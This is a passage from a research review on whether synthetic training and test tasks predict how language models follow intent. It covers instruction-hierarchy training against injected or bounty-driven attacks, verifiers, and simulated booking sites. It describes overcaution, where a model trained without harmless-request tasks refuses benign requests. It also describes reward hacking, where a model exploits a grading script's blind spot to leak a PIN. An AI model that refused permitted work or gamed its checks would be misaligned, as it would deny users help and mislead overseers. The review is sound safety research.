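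To compare two tests, they calculated the *concurrence*, which is the correlation between the models' scores on one test and their scores on the other. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the models. Six models form 15 pairs, so if there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 15

If two tests agree on the order of 12 pairs and disagree on 3, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

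Even the same test didn't fully agree with itself when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points. The average was 0.76, so they counted anything above 0.7 as high. Between different tests, the average was only 0.22, which means that two tests agreed about roughly 61% of the pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests had a high concurrence:

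| | Average concurrence | Pairs of tests above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both written by people | 0.54 | 7 of 28 |
| Both generated | 0.22 | 1 of 45 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 2 of 80 |

For example, when the test examples were longer than the training examples, the pretrained model T5 got 41% right on GeoQuery and a simple older network got 19%. On SCAN, T5 got 14% and the older network 15%.

Synthetic tests therefore predicted results on natural ones poorly, but they predicted results on other synthetic tests hardly any better. The artificial origin of the data may not be the main reason for the poor agreement between synthetic and natural tests. Both human-written datasets involve translating questions into database queries, while SCAN and COGS involve quite different tasks. Although COGS is also synthetic, it had the highest average agreement with the other tests (0.36). This suggests that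 designers should care at least as much about whether a synthetic task resembles the natural one as about who wrote the examples.

Even the choice of words affected the rankings. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words in three of the datasets with random strings, similar to invented words like "wug" and "dax". The pretrained models did much worse, while the others hardly changed, so the pretrained models had probably benefited from knowing the original words. The concurrence between a test and its renamed version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. But renaming didn't make the tests less representative of the rest. On average, the renamed tests agreed with the unaltered ones about as well as the originals had (0.26 compared with 0.25).

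These models are old and small by current standards. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of models that accept images, found much closer agreement. It tested 25 models on 1,000 generated puzzles and 400 questions about real scenes, with the two sets matched by the reasoning they require. For instance, some puzzles require keeping track of changes, so the real-world set includes questions about the steps of assembling IKEA furniture. Across models, the correlation between scores on the two sets was 0.935.

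The two studies used different measures, but that explains little of the contrast. In normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.935 corresponds to a τ of about 0.77, still far above 0.19. The choice of models probably matters more. The models behind the 0.935 correlation ranged from small ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and their overall scores ranged from 12.5% to 69.8%. A much stronger model does better on almost any test, so even tests of quite different skills would tend to rank these models similarly. Sun and colleagues also trained their models separately for each dataset, while Liu and colleagues tested theirs without further training.

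Near the top, the order is less stable. These are the averages of each model's scores in the benchmark's four categories:

| | Generated puzzles | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point lead on the puzzles disappears on the real-world questions, where Gemini is two points ahead of it, though with only 400 questions that gap could be chance. Qwen is level with Claude on the puzzles but well ahead on the real questions. An intent experiment usually compares students that started as copies of one model and differ only in their training. Their scores are likely to differ by small amounts, like those near the top of this table, so a correlation across all 25 models overstates how much a designer can rely on a synthetic ranking.

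Liu and colleagues also put one solved puzzle before each real-world question. Across four models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points. It rose by 4.9 points on questions about satisfying constraints and fell by the same amount on questions about fine visual detail. The puzzles were chosen at random and often had little to do with the question, so the result is weak evidence about what extended training would achieve. But it illustrates that two tests can rank models alike even if practice on one doesn't help with the other.

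### Training on conflicts between instructions

Some synthetic training teaches a model whose instructions to follow. A chatbot may receive a system message from the company that provides it, instructions from an app's developer, requests from a user, and text from tools such as a search engine. In *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prioritize these sources in that order, which OpenAI calls the *instruction hierarchy*.

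The hierarchy has an exact definition. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the sources from highest to lowest priority. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In words, each source can narrow down the acceptable responses, but it has no effect if it would rule out everything that is left.

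Even this definition can differ from what people mean. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN and for a reply in French. No response can satisfy the system message and both requests. Read literally, the formula then excludes both requests, even the harmless one for French, although most people would probably prefer a refusal in French. The training wouldn't correct this, because the scripts that mark the responses check only the higher-priority instruction, so a refusal in either language would earn the full reward.

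Each training task consists of a high-priority instruction, such as "output must be valid JSON", a gap for a conflicting message, and a Python script that grades the response. A second language model fills the gap with a message designed to make the first model break the instruction, tests it, and revises it based on the script's result. The instructions are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model obeyed the wrong source, not that it lacked the skill to obey the right one. In the word-list example, the designer had to count three kinds of answer to tell these two failures apart.

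The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. Over 16 benchmarks, the share of responses that satisfied the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average. That average includes tests that are close to the training, such as new attacks on the same kinds of task. Two of the outside datasets also involve guarding passwords, as some of the training tasks do, and a third uses constraints that a script can check. The scores on the remaining outside datasets are a better measure of transfer:

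| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where system and user conflict | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations where developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations where system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Tutor told by the system not to give away an answer | 96% | 99% |
| Tutor told by the developer not to give away an answer | 97% | 99% |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88% | 95% |
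| RealGuardrails, handwritten prompts | 82% | 89% |

These seven scores rose from 88% to 94% on average, so the training removed about half the failures. The conversations came from people trying to mislead earlier OpenAI models, so they are much more natural than the training tasks. The measurement is less exact, though, because tests like these often need a language model to judge the responses.

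The training helped with related problems too. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's own test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The score on CyberSecEval 2, an academic benchmark that covers similar attacks, rose only from 88% to 91%.

In another test, 127 people tried to make the models break their instructions for cash bounties. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. The tasks were of the same types as in training, so this is evidence that the trained model can resist new attackers, but it doesn't show how the model handles new kinds of instruction.

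The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scripted tasks, because the original GPT-5-Mini received none of this extra training. The researchers also mixed in some tasks in areas such as writing and tool use to preserve the model's other abilities, which may have contributed to the gains. OpenAI's public summary, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), adds that the company's models already learn the hierarchy in training. GPT-5-Mini had therefore probably seen many natural conflicts, and the scripted tasks may have strengthened behavior it had already learned.

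The model also got worse on two measures. Its scores in science and mathematics held steady, but its responses beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists both declines in a table headed "No capability regressions", and Guo and colleagues call them slight. However, they use the comparison with o1 to measure how well the model follows instructions, so that decline partly offsets the gains. A model can get better at choosing between conflicting instructions while getting a little worse at carrying out ordinary ones.

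A further experiment shows how scripted tasks can teach the wrong rule. A model can often satisfy a script by refusing to do anything, since a refusal doesn't reveal a PIN. The researchers therefore included tasks where a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal earns nothing. They also trained a copy of the model without these tasks:

| | With the harmless requests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
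| Satisfies the higher-priority instruction | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Handles harmless requests without refusing | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety-related conversations | 77.3% | 61.3% |

An experimenter who looked only at the first row would choose the worse model. The rule "refuse when a request looks suspicious" fitted the reduced training set almost as well as the intended rule, and the model kept following it in realistic conversations, where it was less helpful.

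### From coloured shapes to natural pictures

Models that draw pictures also have to follow natural-language instructions, and a program can check some of these. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, generated prompts such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". Their program creates a scene of coloured shapes, lists statements that are true of it, and turns some of them into a prompt, which guarantees that the prompt describes something that can be drawn.

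Another program grades the picture. It sorts the pixels by colour, groups touching pixels into objects, and classifies each outline as a circle, square or triangle. It then checks the number, size and position of the objects. Researchers usually train image models with learned judges instead, which make mistakes that an image model can exploit.

The University of Washington researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 100,000 of the easier prompts. The model's score on GenEval, a benchmark with prompts about everyday objects, rose from 0.616 to 0.729. The largest gains were in placing objects correctly and drawing the right number of them, which the training had covered. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's in 71.6% of comparisons.

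This is good evidence that training on synthetic scenes can help with natural instructions. But the model's score for drawing requested text also rose, from 0.476 to 0.587, even though it was trained only on coloured shapes. Some of the improvement may have come from something more general, such as following the prompt more closely, and the experiment doesn't separate this from better counting and placement.

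The model also picked up unwanted features of the training scenes. When asked for a vase, it drew a flat shape without shading. Its scores on two measures of visual quality also fell slightly. Mixing the shapes with prompts about real objects restored the vase's shading. People still preferred images from the model trained on the mixture to those from a model trained on the real objects alone, but in a smaller majority of comparisons (58.6%).

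The researchers also trained a copy of the model only on real objects, using prompts and rewards from GenEval2, a related benchmark that relies on a learned judge. This copy scored 0.688 on GenEval, below the 0.729 of the model trained on shapes, but it scored 0.454 on GenEval2, compared with 0.268 for the shapes model. Which training looks better therefore depends on the benchmark. The two training runs differed in both prompts and judge, so the comparison can't show how much a more reliable reward contributed.

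Because the generator controls complexity, Li and colleagues could also measure how far the easy training reached. They trained a third copy on the full range of prompts. For prompts more complex than any in the easy set, the model with easy training achieved the following shares of the third copy's gain over the original model:

| Complexity of the prompt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 21–26 | 38% |
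| 26–31 | 22% |
| 31–48 | 6% |

This resembles a supervisor who judges easy cases correctly and says nothing about hard ones. Her influence weakens as the prompts get harder, but an average over all prompts would hide that decline. The natural-language benchmarks have no comparable scale of complexity, so their average gains could hide one too.

### What puzzle training does for written problems

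Most research on synthetic training concerns reasoning, where a right answer is easy to define. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then tested them on two established collections of mathematics problems:

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.5% → 58.2% | 76.2% → 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1% → 46.2% | 77.1% → 77.6% |

The standard errors are about 0.7 points for MATH and 1.2 for GSM8K, so only Qwen's gain of 9.7 points clearly exceeds chance variation. The two models were trained on the same kinds of problem, but one improved far more than the other. A result from a single student model is therefore weak evidence about whether a domain transfers.

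Within the generated tasks, training on one subject sometimes improved scores in another. Training Qwen on algorithms raised its score in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. But training it on algebra lowered its score on ARC-style grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

Zeng and colleagues, whose environments supply both the problems and the verifiers, also tested whether more training of any kind would have had the same effect. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was no longer improving much on its original data. Training on their 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. In a separate experiment that held the training procedure fixed, training on the environments also produced scores about two points higher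 than training on a large collection of mathematics problems.

The researchers also compared training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and tested the models on 50 others. Each increase improved the results, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. This is some support for using many synthetic domains in an intent experiment instead of one large one. But the six natural benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and logic, and none tests whether a model follows instructions.

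*Reasoning Core* has the most closely matched comparison. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, replaced a fifth of a model's ordinary training text with generated problems, keeping the total amount of training the same. The researchers, from the University of Lille and Inria, compared their own collection of 50 generators with three others. These are some of the results for a model of 3 billion parameters, averaged over five runs:

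| Generated problems added | DROP (reading comprehension) | LogiQA (logic) | BBH-test (algorithmic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 42.3 |

Training on problems from Reasoning Gym, a library built by Stojanovski and colleagues, made the model better at answering questions about written passages but worse at algorithmic tasks, even though the algorithmic tasks look more like the training problems. Apparent similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to what will transfer. On LogiQA, no collection changed the score by more than about a point.

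The comparison favours Reasoning Core in some respects. Sileo and colleagues designed its problems for this kind of training, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, while Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were mainly meant for reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues also refined Reasoning Core during the project but used the other two collections mostly unchanged.

Which problems help also depends on the model being trained. When Sileo and colleagues ranked individual tasks by their usefulness for training, two sizes of the same model agreed on which task was more useful in 84% to 94% of pairs. Models from different families agreed on only 34% to 72% of pairs, and in SynLogic they disagreed more often than they agreed.

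Correct training material didn't always transfer well either. For tasks such as finding a route through a graph, teaching the model every step of a standard algorithm worked less well than teaching it only the final answer, even when the researchers shortened the steps or gave both versions the same amount of training. They caution that their results don't establish any improvement on open-ended tasks, which include most of what people ask chatbots to do.

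### Is the same cause at work in both?

A student that stops after two invented words because its supervisor did would be failing for the same reason as a programming model that writes whatever its reviewer will approve. Both would have learned to predict their supervisors' judgment instead of following the instruction. Similar model rankings on synthetic and natural-language tests can't establish this shared cause, because a generally stronger model may do better on both for unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues likewise note that their 0.935 correlation doesn't show that models solve puzzles and real-world problems by the same internal process.

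The experiment with harmless requests comes closer, because it changed one feature of the synthetic training and then looked for a matching change in natural conversations. Removing the tasks that penalized refusals made the model refuse more in both the synthetic tasks and natural conversations. This suggests that an ambiguity in synthetic training can cause the same unwanted habit in natural use. However, this is only one comparison on one company's model. The scripts also gave correct verdicts in both versions of the training, so the experiment tested the effect of missing evidence, not of a supervisor's mistakes.

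All of these training gains provide limited evidence about intent because the scripts give correct verdicts. A model that learned to obey the system message would earn the same reward as one that learned to satisfy the script, and either could improve on the natural benchmarks. The two rules would call for different behaviour if the scripts had a planned blind spot, but the real ones have none. For example, if the script for "never reveal the PIN" read only the first 200 words of a response, it would judge short responses correctly but reward a long one that gave away the PIN in its last line. Training on long responses would then favour satisfying the script over obeying the system message.

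For the same reason, a large gain from correct rewards doesn't predict what will happen with flawed ones. Two training methods might both reach 94% with the real script. With the script that reads only 200 words, one might still reach 90% on long responses while the other falls to 50% because it teaches the model to exploit the unread text. The difference appears only in the second experiment, which is the one that resembles the programmer's situation. The coloured shapes and reasoning problems have the same limitation, since their verifiers were meant to be right about every answer.

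Mistakes in a verifier can turn it into a weak supervisor. Sileo and colleagues found significant defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks they checked, including a scorer that gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. Training with that scorer would reward wrong answers as much as correct ones. But to learn about intent from such a mistake, an experimenter would have to know exactly where it occurs and compare a model trained with the faulty verifier to one trained with a corrected version.

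Burns and colleagues tested weak supervisors on both language tasks and chess puzzles. Bootstrapping, which uses a chain of progressively larger models, helped on chess but made no difference in predicting which replies people prefer. Someone who had tested it only on chess would have recommended it for both.

That result is evidence against assuming that a weak-supervision method will work equally well in both kinds of domain. It is less informative about synthetic domains in general, because the chess puzzles came from a website and the student already knew the game from pretraining. The two kinds of task also differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show why bootstrapping helped in chess.

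## What do artificial domains leave out, and how far can it be put back?

An experimenter can take a single instruction, such as "Book me the cheapest flight that gets in before noon," and make it more realistic one step at a time, instead of comparing tasks as different as chess puzzles and chatbot preferences.

In its most artificial form, each flight is a row of numbers, with the price first and then the hour of each landing:

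- 340, 11
- 210, 10, 15
- 180, 16

The instruction is "mip tud". "Mip" removes every row whose last number is 12 or more, and "tud" picks the remaining row with the smallest first number, so the intended answer is the $340 flight. The weak supervisor looks only at the first landing time. She is always right about direct flights, but the $210 flight stops somewhere at 10:00 and reaches its destination at 15:00, so she picks it by mistake. A student that ignored "mip" would pick the $180 flight. A program can therefore distinguish the intended answer from the supervisor's answer and from other mistakes.

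### Intent that is vague and can change

"Mip" has a strict cut-off, but a traveller who asks to arrive before noon might accept landing at 12:05 to save $100. Whether "cheapest" includes the baggage fee depends on whether she is bringing a bag. If every flight arrives in the afternoon, "mip tud" returns whatever the designer specified, while the traveller might prefer to fly the night before. She might also change her mind when she sees that arriving in the morning costs $160 more.

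However, the programmer in the original example is worried about clear failures, where vagueness matters less. A traveller who asks to arrive before noon doesn't want to land at 15:00 because someone misread the timetable. A designer can limit the test to cases where every reasonable reading gives the same answer, or let the verifier accept several answers. Such a test can still show whether the student copies the supervisor's mistake, though not how it handles borderline requests.

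A generator can also add some context and changes of mind. It could give half of the travellers a meeting at 13:00, or send a later message saying the afternoon is fine after all. But the designer plans these changes in advance, while real people also change their minds because of what they are shown. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) looked for this effect by comparing people who had answered a language model's questions with people who had written down their own preferences. It found no shift in the overall distribution of later judgments between the two groups, but individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

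### Mistakes that have causes

The word-list supervisor stops after two words for no particular reason, but human mistakes usually have causes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that people who give feedback are sometimes irrational, may see only part of the situation, and want different things. The paper treats all of these as *hidden context*, which affects a person's judgment but isn't observed by the learning algorithm. It writes the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is what the algorithm observes and z is the hidden context. In the flight example, z could be the traveller's income. An algorithm that observes only a has to merge the choices of rich and poor travellers into one ranking, which may suit neither group.

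Simulated users often leave this out. The one in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) has exact preferences and a flat 10% chance of giving the wrong label. The synthetic participants in *From Weights to Words* (2026) make noisy choices, and they also make mistakes 10% of the time when correcting the model's guesses about them. A student can average out these random errors, but not the flight supervisor's, because the supervisor makes the same mistake whenever a cheap connection lands early.

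A designer can give the supervisor's mistake a cause and still keep an exact answer key. Suppose the supervisor is a program that sees a booking page showing only the first landing time. In some training examples, the designer adds the final arrival time, and the supervisor's labels become correct. The student also sees the page, so it has a way to work out that the supervisor's goal was always to arrive before noon, and which labels to trust. The student would have no such clue if the supervisor simply stopped after two words.

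Real people could also label the flights in a hurry, while a program computes the correct labels. Their mistakes would be more realistic, and probably easier for a model trained on a lot of human text to imitate. But the experimenter would no longer control where the mistakes occur, and would need many labels to find out.

### Is a student without human text a fair test?

Human text is full of examples of one person asking for something and another doing it. Often the person asking can't judge the result, as when a car owner relies on a mechanic. If language models follow new instructions sensibly because they were trained on such examples, a student trained from scratch lacks what would make a real system succeed. Its failure would reveal little about chatbots, which are all trained on human text. The grammar experiments give this argument some support, since RoBERTa often relied on the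 intended kind of rule only after training on about 30 billion words.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano raised the opposite concern that pretraining makes the test too easy, because it helps the model on the test but wouldn't help on subjects that no human understands.

One possible answer is that the model learns a general habit of doing what people ask, which could carry over to subjects nobody has written about. A story about an honest mechanic doesn't depend on the details of the engine. But people also write about mechanics who charge for unnecessary repairs, and a model can learn from the same text what customers will believe. Pretraining could therefore strengthen either rule.

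Christiano's experiments use subjects where the model's abilities already generalize, so a lack of ability is a poor excuse for failing. He would be fairly sceptical of anyone who dismissed current models' failures on such tests because they expected future models to pass just by being smarter.

Since neither kind of student is neutral, the surprising results are the most informative. It would be worrying if a pretrained student copied its supervisor despite all the text about helping people in its pretraining data, and encouraging if a student trained from scratch followed the stated intention after the designer had ruled out a preference for simple rules.

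As a middle course, Christiano suggests testing subjects that most bilingual people don't know, such as the translation of technical language. A designer could start with common subjects and move to ones that hardly appear in the pretraining text. If the student stayed honest throughout, the designer would have more reason to expect honesty on subjects nobody has written about, though this would still be an extrapolation.

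### From invented words to a booking site

The smallest step towards realism is to keep the rows of numbers and replace "mip tud" with the English sentence. The verifier stays the same once the designer has decided whether landing at exactly 12:00 counts. The sentence gives the student evidence of the intention beyond the supervisor's labels. But the student has also learned in pretraining that a connecting flight arrives when it reaches its destination, so it may avoid the supervisor's mistake for that reason alone. Running the same tests with both wordings would show how much this prior knowledge matters.

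Real users often don't state everything they want, so the next step is to hide the preference from the student. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) did this with flight booking. The user's preferences are a list of weights, θ, on features such as price and carrier. The user comments on one set of flights after another, and the system updates its estimate each time:

p(θ | all comments) ∝ p(θ | latest comment) × p(θ | earlier comments)

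The system then has to book from new sets of flights without further instructions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) uses a later version in which the model learns from the user's choices instead. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives the exact rules of this task. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and never changes. After every round, the model sees which flight the user liked best, and a program can calculate the best recommendation from the choices so far.

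With only two features, cheapness and earliness, there are 25 possible travellers. Ten care more about earliness, ten care more about cheapness, and five weigh them equally. Suppose a traveller chooses between two flights, one better by one unit on earliness and the other better by one unit on cheapness, and she picks the earlier one. If all 25 travellers were equally likely at first, and those who weigh the features equally choose at random, the probability that she cares more about earliness rises from 40% to 80%.

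The experimenter can now check answers against both what the traveller really wants and the best guess from what she has revealed. A student that matches only the best guess has made a reasonable mistake. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without specific training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. An intent test would have to count answers based on such assumptions separately, and would also need a weak supervisor, which this design lacks. The design also limits what a person can want to a fixed list of features with constant weights. The designer could change the weights at a known round, but a real traveller may care about something that isn't on the list.

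In simulated software, the student has to make the booking itself. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes six simulated applications, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, that Microsoft used to train small models to operate a web browser. The researchers recorded people using similar software, had a coding agent build a copy, and corrected it, typically over three to five rounds. Since they control the database behind each application, they can define success as a condition on its contents. For the flight, the condition would be that the database has one new booking, for the $340 flight in the traveller's name, and is otherwise unchanged. Mistakes do no harm, because the researchers reset the database after each attempt. The copies are also realistic enough to be useful, since training on replicas of four websites raised success on the live sites from 73.4%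 to 83.4%.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used language models to generate 500 simulated websites, including shops and banks. Each task has a condition C(s), which is 1 if the website's state s satisfies it and 0 otherwise. At first, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed, because of problems such as missing buttons and broken links. As with the impossible river crossings, we learn nothing about a student when it fails an unsolvable task. Automated checks and repairs raised the share that could be completed to 94.8%.

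This is how the flight instruction changes along the way:

| Form of the instruction | What is exact | What may be latent | What resembles real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mip tud" with rows of numbers | The rule, the answer and the supervisor's limit | How to compare numbers, and the habit of obeying every word | A supervisor who misjudges some cases |
| English sentence with rows of numbers | The answer, once the designer has settled borderline cases | Also the meaning of the words and how connecting flights work | The wording |
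| Preference shown only by choices | The user's weights and the best guess from the choices | Also assumptions about what travellers usually want | Working out what someone wants |
| Simulated booking site | The changes to the database, and success if a program checks the condition | Also how booking sites work | A long task with lasting effects |
| Real booking | The ticket and the payment, but not what the traveller meant | All of the above | Everything |

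### Where exactness is lost

A database shows exactly what the student did, but a judge still has to decide whether the instruction meant that. In *Fara-1.5*, a program lists every row that changed, and then a language model judges whether the task called for those changes and no others. Suppose the student books the $210 flight. The program would report the booking correctly, but the judge might notice the 10:00 landing, overlook the 15:00 one and approve. The student would then get full marks for copying its supervisor's mistake. Awadallah and colleagues report that this judge makes fewer errors than the one they use for live websites. But even a few errors could spoil an intent test if the judge makes them in the same cases as the supervisor.

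For tasks that only involve looking something up, they compare the student's answer with one prepared in advance. A designer could avoid the judge for bookings too, by writing the condition first and generating the sentence from it, as with the prompts about coloured shapes.

The websites that Zhang and colleagues generated don't need a judge to mark the final result, but they still rely on language models. One writes both the instructions and the conditions. The feasibility check looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies the condition, but it doesn't check that the condition matches the instruction. A task that asked for a morning flight but accepted any booking would pass. A language model also proposes the database changes when the student does something like submitting an order. A program rejects any proposal that breaks the site's rules, but a change can obey the rules and still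 be wrong. The simulator's fidelity to a reference version was 96.3%, so a student that followed the instruction could occasionally lose marks because of a simulator error.

Designers have to define even what counts as permission. In the *Fara-1.5* pipeline, a language model sorts tasks into eight types by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the user has authorized any irreversible step, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal details. "You have my permission to submit the purchase" counts as permission to pay, but "Please book me a flight" does not, so the student has to ask first. Asking is a sensible precaution, but many travellers would think that "book" was permission enough. The designers have stipulated what the user meant, just as they would for "mip".

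When the student can ask questions, experimenters often use another language model to answer them. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. This removes a step the task was supposed to test, and the problem may not show up in the final score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of whom were too cooperative. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could shift an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A designer can avoid these problems by having a program reveal facts from a fixed list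 only when the student asks for them, but the conversation will be less natural.

The people who played customers also disagreed with the exact check, in which a program compared the final database from each conversation with the expected one. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. For instance, it can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and it may reject a different solution that the customer would accept. Others have also found errors in the benchmark's tasks.

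But some of the customers may have been wrong. They were playing a part and may not have checked every detail of a booking, even though the interface displayed the agent's actions. In that case, the disagreement is an example of weak supervision, with people approving work that doesn't do what they asked. Reviewers with access to the database could check the disputed conversations to find out how often each explanation applies.

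Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a language-model judge that saw only the web pages. It overestimated the student's progress when a page looked right but the hidden database fields were wrong. A designer could turn this into an intent test by training one student on the verdicts of such a judge and another on the database condition. The second student would provide the strong ceiling. The judge's mistakes would have a natural cause, and a program could still score both students exactly. Neither *Fara-1.5* nor *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports such an experiment, though both projects have built most of what it would need.
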